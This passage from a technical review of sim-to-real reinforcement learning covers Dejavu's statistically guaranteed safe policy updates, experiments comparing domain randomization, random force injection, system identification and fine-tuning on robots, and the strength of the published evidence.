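wₜ = [π_new(a₀ | s₀) / π_run(a₀ | s₀)] × … × [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_run(aₜ | sₜ)].

If the candidate is twice as likely to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one recording can dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore penalizes differences from the running policy when it trains the candidate, and caps the weights. Its statistic for one recording is

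X = Σ γᵗ · min(wₜ, w_max) · cₜ.

In the experiments, w_max was e, or about 2.7. Dejavu caps the product instead of each factor because ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in the product. Capping every factor at 1, as some learning algorithms do, would give the risky action described earlier a weight of 1 and an estimate of 0.02, so the test would miss the whole increase in harm.

There is no data on costs after the last recorded step H, so the test allows for the most they could add, γ^H · c_max / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, this is 0.004 after 1,000 steps but 36.6 after 100, so short recordings are useful only if the task itself ends at the last recorded step.

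### A bound that holds whenever the test stops

An estimate of 0.04 could be low by chance, so the test needs an upper bound that accounts for this. Ordinary confidence bounds hold for an amount of data fixed in advance. If a developer recalculates such a bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good, each recalculation is another chance to get a bound that is too low, so the bound will be wrong more often than its stated error rate.

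Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe bounds that hold at every sample size at once. To test whether an average could be as high as m, a statistician starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that the next observation will fall below m. After an observation Y between 0 and 1, the money is multiplied by

1 + b · (m − Y),

where b is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing Y. If the true average is m, the bets are fair and the money neither grows nor shrinks on average. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If it does reach 1/α, the statistician can rule out m.

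Suppose a robot has had no accidents in 20 independent trials, and we want to test whether its accident rate could be 10%. With b = 0.56, close to the largest bet Dejavu permits, each clean trial multiplies the money by about 1.056 and each accident halves it. After 20 clean trials, the money is about 2.9. To reject a 10% rate at α = 0.05, it has to reach 20, which takes 56 clean trials. With a bet twice as large, 29 clean trials would be enough, but a single accident would lose all the money.

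Dejavu divides X by its largest possible value to scale it to between 0 and 1, then applies this method. The candidate passes once the upper bound on its cost, including the allowance for later steps, is at or below the limit. Until then, the running policy keeps collecting data, and the developer can check the result after every batch without weakening the guarantee.

### One error budget for all updates

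A developer who keeps improving a policy will run many tests, and each can be wrong. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced an earlier method, HCPI, which also uses importance weighting. It uses a fifth of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it, because a candidate would pass too easily if tested on the data used to choose it. Each test has an error probability of at most δ. The paper bounded the probability of error over k rounds by 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.075, the corrected bound exceeds 1 after 14 rounds, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

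Dejavu divides a fixed total α among an unlimited number of tests by releasing it in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With α = 0.075, the first release is 0.0375. Dejavu assigns half of that, about 0.019, to the first test and holds back the rest for later candidates in case the first one fails. If the first candidate passes, the next test receives the first test's 0.019 plus 0.008 from the next release.

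A test can pass its share on because, if it deployed a safe policy, it made no error and the share is still unused. If it deployed an unsafe policy, the guarantee has already failed, and later mistakes cannot make it fail again. After a long series of successes, each test therefore still has an error level of about 0.65α instead of one near zero. When a candidate fails, the developer can test the next one on the same recordings, provided they were not used to train or choose that candidate.

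Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most α plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. This bound holds however inaccurate the simulator is. A poor simulator produces more candidates that fail the test or need a lot of data to pass, but the probability that an unsafe candidate passes still cannot exceed its test's error level.

### Three benchmarks with optimistic simulators

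Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks. In each, they used a second simulator as the target domain and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. They did 20 training runs per task, each with a different random seed.

| Task | A step costs 1 if the agent | Cost limit | Difference in the target domain | Target steps used by Dejavu, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | runs faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, slightly less mass and damping | 9.57 of 10 million |
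| PointGoal | is in a hazard zone or by a wall | 8 | Similar, plus a one-step delay | 8.65 of 10 million |
| IcyLake | is on an icy tile | 1.4 | Success parameter of 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 | 0.80 of 1 million |

The total error budget was 10%, with 7.5% for the tests and 2.5% for the initial policy. Dejavu stayed within it on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was also safe but hardly improved on the initial policy, even though it used almost all of its target data. Thomas and colleagues had already listed high data needs as a drawback of their method. Its strictest version makes no simplifying assumptions and tends to be too conservative.

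Constrained policy optimization, trained directly in the target domain, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. This is consistent with its theory, which only bounds how large a violation can be after each update.

SPiDR was safe on all three tasks but earned less reward than Dejavu. It used no target data for training, but Tangri and Calliess chose its λ by testing four or five values on three target-domain seeds each. SPiDR's own rule gave starting values of 7, 0.66 and 120, and the chosen values were 0.1, 0.1 and 5. With λ at 120, no policy on IcyLake could meet the penalized limit. SPiDR's safety here therefore depended partly on target data that was not counted in the comparison.

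The experiments do not confirm Dejavu's theorem exactly. The theorem assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, which would make the average capped weight 1, but it was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks. The cap can only lower the estimated cost, so it makes unsafe candidates look safer. If the missing weight were spread evenly over the steps, the estimate for HalfCheetahVelocity could be too low by as much as 0.20 × 100 = 20, four times the limit. The real error is probably much smaller, because that figure assumes the maximum cost at every affected step, and separate evaluations found the deployed policies safe often enough to meet the 10% budget. However, with 20 seeds, that budget allows only two unsafe runs, too few to measure the error rate precisely.

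### What Dejavu needs from the real system

Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as the main limitation. They prove that a candidate needs, on average, at least

2 · ln(1/α) · (R − d) / s

recordings, where α is the error level of its test, R is the largest possible value of X, and s is the slack, the amount by which the candidate's cost lies below the limit d. On HalfCheetahVelocity, R is about 272. A candidate with a true cost of 4 has a slack of 1 and would need at least about 2,100 recordings at the first test's error level, more than twice the 1,024 that one test may collect. A candidate with a cost of 2 would need at least about 700. The test therefore often refuses safe policies that come close to the limit. At the Open Ant's 0.12 seconds a step, 2,100 recordings of 1,000 steps would take 70 hours. That may be acceptable for a machine that does useful work all day under its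 current policy, but not for a laboratory robot that someone has to reset.

The running policy must also give some probability to every action that the candidate might take. Thomas and colleagues note that importance weighting otherwise underestimates the candidate's return. Such an error is cautious for a reward but dangerous for a cost, because if the running policy never takes a risky action, the recordings contain no harm from it and the action's estimated cost is zero. The running policy therefore has to keep some randomness. Large improvements require a series of small changes, each with its own test.

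The initial policy has to be safe by design, or the developer has to verify it with recordings of it running on the real system, which means running it before anyone knows whether it is safe. On HalfCheetahVelocity, Tangri and Calliess trained the initial policy with a simulated cost limit of 0.5, a tenth of the real one, and checked it on 256 target episodes. They chose that limit by testing policies under the worst conditions in the target range, which a developer could not do if the real system were unknown. SPiDR could supply the initial policy, since Dejavu works with policies from any training method, but its safety would again rest on assumptions about the simulators.

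Finally, Dejavu assumes that the dynamics do not change and that the recordings are independent, with starting states drawn from a fixed distribution. If a robot's feet wear down, as the Open Ant's do, its dynamics may no longer match those in the recordings. The guarantee also covers only the average cost.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a safe policy and continues learning from there on the real system. In hardware tests, this roughly doubled the reward while meeting the safety constraint throughout. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses policies that imitate demonstrations. Its method learns to detect when the dynamics have changed too much and then stops acting. It does not certify that the policy will work under the new dynamics, but its guarantees assume nothing about the size or form of the change. The method is better suited to robots that can stop safely,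 such as an arm above a table, than to a humanoid in mid-stride.

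## Which approach works better, and how much real experience does it need?

Few experiments compare domain randomization with learning on the real system, and direct comparisons with off-dynamics methods are even rarer. DARC's baselines included fine-tuning, but its target domains were all simulated, and ODRL mainly compares off-dynamics methods with one another. The best evidence comes from several narrower comparisons.

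A fair comparison would give every method the same task, simulator and amount of real data. If one policy gets an hour of fine-tuning on the robot and the other gets no robot time, the result can show that an hour of real experience helps, but not that fine-tuning is the best use of it. The developer could have used that hour to measure friction and motor delay, then retrained the policy in simulation. Real trials used to choose randomization ranges or learning rates should also count toward the amount of real data.

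A fair comparison would also count safety violations, both during learning and afterwards. Suppose a robot falls ten times during fine-tuning and once every 100 hours after that, while a robot using the policy without fine-tuning falls once every 10 hours. The fine-tuned robot has fewer total falls only after about 111 hours of work, so the policy without fine-tuning is safer for shorter jobs.

### Randomized parameters against random forces

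*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) is an early comparison that covered only zero-shot methods. The researchers trained policies in simulation for a Sawyer arm that had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, or tilt a plate to slide an object to a target. To see how well each method works without much tuning for the task, they allowed at most two adjustments after seeing real results.

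One method, random force injection, keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and adds random forces, zero on average, to the joints and objects at every time step. These forces push the simulation into states it would not otherwise reach, so the policy learns to recover from them. The developer sets 7 to 13 force ranges, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for domain randomization. Tuning took a few hours, compared with several days for domain randomization.

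| Training | Reaching, success | Pushing, success | Sliding, success | Sliding, object fell off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Domain randomization with memory | 14% | 33% | 0% | 85% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces with memory | 10% | 38% | 0% | 100% |

The figures for reaching and pushing come from 21 real runs each, and those for sliding from only seven. Valassakis and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best, but that random forces did no worse than domain randomization and took much less work.

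Part of the difference was already present in simulation. On the pushing task, the policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 55% of its simulated tests, while the one trained with random forces succeeded in all of them. The sliding task shows why a comparison should count failures as well as successes. The policy trained with random forces had the only success, but the object fell off the plate in four of its seven runs. With domain randomization, the object always stayed on the plate but never reached the target.

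Memory usually reduced performance, although it had helped Peng and colleagues' robot arm push a puck. Valassakis and colleagues suspect that their episodes were too short to reveal the dynamics, or that the networks needed more tuning. These experiments predate rapid motor adaptation and training on thousands of parallel simulators, so the ranking is out of date, but the warning about hidden tuning effort still applies.

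### Measuring the robot or widening the range

A developer can use a few real trials to measure the robot instead of training on it. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested how much such measurements help and whether a wide randomization range can replace them. Their target was a simulated pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the developer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. In each measurement trial, they applied random torques to the target. They then chose the mass and length that best predicted its next speed, and trained a policy on a range around those values.

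Without measurements, a policy trained on the initial guess had an average return of −771. Five trials raised this to about −420, ten to −344 and fifty to −337. Once measurements were available, widening the range never helped, and the widest range lowered the return by 165 to 198. A policy trained without measurements on a very wide range that included the true values had a return of only −749. Rizvi and Tomar explain that a single policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one, just as the compromise command was mediocre for both the weak and strong joints.

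The figure of ten trials is specific to this set-up. Five trials were enough with half the sensor noise, but twice the noise required nearly fifty. A wider randomization range did help when the initial guess was further from the truth and no measurements were available. Most importantly, only two values were unknown and the simulator's equations were exactly right. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more valuable when the simulator leaves out friction, delay or contact effects.

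When the simulator cannot reproduce the target environment, the most accurate parameters may not produce the best policy. *AdaptSim* (2023) adjusts the simulator to improve task performance rather than to match the real dynamics. On three robotic tasks with such target environments, it achieved one to three times the final performance of methods based on system identification or direct training in the target environment, with about twice the data efficiency.

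### Zero-shot policies against fine-tuning

The closest thing to a direct hardware comparison is Yin and colleagues' Franka arm experiment, in which simulation-guided fine-tuning succeeded where policies without real-world training did poorly. DORAEMON, which widens the randomization automatically, also did poorly, as did ASID, which, like DROPO, fits simulator parameters to a small set of real data.

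Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to physics that no simulator parameter setting could reproduce. When the real arm pushed a puck, for example, the camera delay varied, so the controller ran each command for a different length of time. In hammering, the nail's friction was high and variable, and its contact with the hammer was impractical to model.

These results strongly favour fine-tuning for such tasks, but fine-tuning took up to two hours of robot time, while the other methods had little or no real data. The choice of fine-tuning method also mattered, since ordinary SAC did much worse than simulation-guided fine-tuning.

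Learning from a small amount of real data may also require a large amount of simulated data. SimDist, the method of Levy and colleagues, needed only 15 to 30 minutes on real robots, but for assembly it first trained on 100,000 simulated trajectories. In simulated tests of peg insertion, using a tenth of that data reduced the success rate from 90% to 6%. Using the same amount of data but collecting it only from an expert policy reduced the rate to 10%, because the data then included too few mistakes and recoveries.

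### Using an inaccurate simulator to learn how to explore

A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce a working policy can still be used to train a robot to collect useful data. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that exploring often requires less precision than solving the task. A robot that bumps a puck learns something about how the puck slides, even if the robot can't yet push it to a target.

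A simplified version of their main example shows how large the benefit can be. A robot can leave a corridor at any of 20 steps for a reward of 0.5, or continue to a door at the end. The door leads to a reward of 1 and opens with probability 0.25 in the simulator and 0.75 in reality.

In the simulator, continuing earns 0.25 on average, so the best policy is to leave at once. In reality, continuing would earn 0.75, but a robot that always leaves never finds this out. A robot that chooses at random between leaving and continuing reaches the door only about once in a million (2²⁰) episodes. A policy trained in the simulator to reach the door gets there every time, because the simulated and real corridors are identical up to the door. A few dozen visits are then enough to show that the real door usually opens.

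Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version of this result for episodes of H steps, with A possible actions and known rewards between 0 and 1 per step. They assume that:

- the simulated and real next-state distributions differ by at most ε_sim in total variation for every state and action;
- in each environment, the probability of a next state is a product φ(s, a) · μ(s′) of two lists of d numbers, and the developer knows φ for the simulator only;
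- policies in the simulator can reach every direction in the space of these lists φ, with λ > 0 measuring how easily they do so;
- the set F of possible critics is rich enough to contain the exact result of updating any of its members, in both environments.

If ε_sim ≤ λ / (64·d·H·A³), their algorithm finds a policy within any chosen ε of the best real return, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of real episodes it needs is at most of order

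d² · H¹⁶ / ε⁸ · log(H·|F| / δ).

The algorithm has four steps:

1. In the simulator, train a set of exploration policies for each step h that together cover all the directions.
2. In the real environment, follow one of these policies up to step h, then act at random for the rest of the episode.
3. Fit a critic to the collected data, working backwards from the last step, and derive a policy from it.
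4. Test this policy and the simulator's best policy in the real environment, and keep the better one.

The random actions in the second step are essential. Two actions may have identical effects in the simulator, so an exploration policy can cover everything there without trying both. If the untried action is better in reality, the robot would never discover this without random actions. The key step of the proof shows that the exploration policies bring the robot close enough to every relevant real state that a short series of random actions, logarithmic in length, can take it the rest of the way. With two actions to choose from, the right series of five comes up on average once in 32 attempts, compared with about once in a million for a series of 20.

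The required number of episodes therefore grows as a power of H. With ordinary random exploration, it can grow exponentially, even if the robot starts with the simulator's best policy.

The theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of how much data is needed. In the corridor example that Wagenmaker and colleagues analyse, the condition becomes ε_sim ≤ 1/(8,192·H), or about 0.000006 for 20 steps. By the simulation lemma, direct transfer from a simulator that accurate loses at most 0.005 of a possible return of 20. The theorem's upper bound for getting within 0.001 of the best policy is about 10⁴⁶ episodes, even without its constant and logarithm. The theorem shows that exploration policies can change how the number of episodes needed grows with the length of the task, but the evidence for using them on robots comes from experiments.

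In the main experiment, a Franka arm had to push a puck from the centre of a table to its edge. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies in simulation, rewarding each for making progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. They varied the table's friction and added noise to the observations. On the real arm, these policies collected data for an SAC policy that was learning the task. They compared this approach with using SAC to fine-tune the best simulated policy on only the data it collected itself.

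After about 90 minutes of fine-tuning, the arm solved the task in all six runs with exploration policies and in none of the six without them. Policies trained with domain randomization also failed without fine-tuning, and training from scratch on the real arm did worse than either form of transfer. In a simulated hammering task, where both methods used domain randomization, exploration policies led to faster learning and a higher final success rate.

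This is good evidence that a simulator can be useful even when direct transfer fails. But the comparison measured reward and success, not damage, and deliberately varied behaviour could be dangerous on a robot that falls easily. SAC's settings may also explain part of the difference, since As and colleagues later found settings in their hardware study that let SAC improve policies on three real robots.

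### How strong the published evidence is

In their November 2026 survey, He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 of the papers, the experiment compared conditions that differed only in what was transferred and used the same amount of target data. Only 15 of those papers also reported both the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. They found no independent replications of any claim, which they define as repeats of the specific comparison by a group with no shared authors under closely similar conditions.

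These figures cover five kinds of transfer, including between tasks, between robot bodies and from human demonstrations. Of the 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality, 34 were controlled, and three of those also reported variation. One person did most of the grading, the papers were not a random sample, and the graded set ended in July 2026.

A high grade is also weak evidence about which approach is better. A paper on zero-shot transfer can earn one by comparing policies trained with and without randomization, even if it tests no method that learns on the robot. He and Xu therefore call for matched ablations, which remove one component at a time.

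The hardware results that most favour fine-tuning are not fully independent, because Kevin Huang and Abhishek Gupta co-wrote all three papers, on simulation-guided fine-tuning, SimDist and exploration policies. The results agree across different methods, but no separate group has repeated the comparisons yet.

### The approaches side by side

The amounts of data below come from experiments on different robots and tasks, so they indicate rough scale and don't rank the methods.

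| Approach | Real data needed | Exposure to harm | Assumption about the simulator | Response to change over time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization without memory | None for training, though choosing the ranges may take trials | Only the finished policy runs, but its first real run may fail | The real dynamics lie in or near the randomization range | Tolerates changes within the range but doesn't adjust to them | Too cautious within the range, or sudden failure outside it |
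| Domain randomization with memory | None for training | As above, plus mistakes while the policy infers the dynamics | As above, and recent history reveals the relevant differences | Adjusts within seconds to changes like those in training | Mistakes missing physics for a familiar condition |
| Randomization fitted to real data | A few trials or an existing log | Low with a log, higher if unfinished policies collect the data | Some parameter values reproduce the real system | Needs new recordings and retraining | A narrow range around the wrong values |
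| Off-dynamics reinforcement learning | Often 100,000 steps online or 5,000 logged transitions, in simulated tests | Unfinished policies run online, but with logs only the finished policy runs | Simulated data resemble useful real data; DARC needs full support | Needs new target data | Avoids good actions whose effects differ between the domains |
| Fine-tuning | Minutes to a few hours per task | Highest, because the policy is still learning on the robot | The simulated policy or its values are a useful starting point | Can keep learning, but may forget earlier skills | Early collapse, forgetting or damage |

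### Conditions that favour each approach

Domain randomization is better suited to walking on firm ground because simulators model rigid bodies comparatively well, a fall can be expensive, and training a new policy in simulation is fast. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, that learned in simulation to follow speed commands within 15 minutes. Training included rough terrain, delayed actions, varied masses and, in the hardest setting, a push every one to three seconds. If such a policy fails on the robot, correcting the simulator and retraining is often faster than fine-tuning.

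However, randomization has to cover the right differences. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes tests of a walking robot on uneven ground. The robot did well in one test using a policy trained without randomization, but fell in some trials using a policy trained with varied friction. Training on progressively steeper slopes, up to 20 degrees, helped the robot cross uneven terrain.

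Even walking can require real data if the ground behaves in ways the simulator doesn't model. Before fine-tuning, Levy and colleagues' Unitree Go2 robot had trouble on a Teflon-covered slope of only 3 to 6 degrees.

Fine-tuning often works better for handling objects, because success depends on contact that simulators reproduce badly. Cloth is an extreme case. He and Xu cite a 2018 system that trained on randomized simulations and then handled real cloth without further training. It succeeded about 90% of the time on its easiest task, but only about 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. They conclude that increasing the randomization helped least with materials like cloth. Learning on the real system is also less risky for an arm than for a humanoid, since an arm bolted to a table can stop safely and a person can put the object back.

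The number of robots matters too. One randomized policy can run on a thousand robots with slightly different motors, whereas fine-tuning each one for an hour would take a thousand hours of robot time. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a single expensive machine, or when all the robots share an error that fine-tuning on one of them can correct.

Off-dynamics methods that learn from logs suit systems that already run under a trusted controller, where testing an unfinished policy would be unacceptable. The log has to include the actions that matter, and there is still little evidence from physical robots.

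### Combining the approaches

Most developers can use both approaches. For a developer with a simulator and little real data, He and Xu suggest measuring the dynamics that can be measured, randomizing those that remain uncertain, and giving the policy a memory. This agrees with Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum results. Fine-tuning can then start from a policy that already tolerates some error and correct the errors that remain.

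RCAN, a grasping system that He and Xu also describe, was trained on randomized images and grasped real objects 70% of the time without any real training. After fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as a system trained on 580,000 real attempts. The main difference between simulation and reality in this task was in the images, so the approach may save less real data when the dynamics differ.

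The way a policy fails can indicate what to try next. If a randomized policy moves too cautiously, He and Xu advise testing whether the randomization range is too wide. If it fails suddenly, they advise comparing real and simulated trajectories to look for physics missing from the simulator.

Before deciding to fine-tune, a developer can run a small pilot. He and Xu recommend training both the transferred policy and a well-tuned policy that uses only target data, at several amounts of real experience that the developer could collect. The resulting curves show whether starting from simulation leads to a better final policy or only a faster start. If the robot can hurt someone or break itself, the pilot should also record every fall, collision and takeover by a safeguard.
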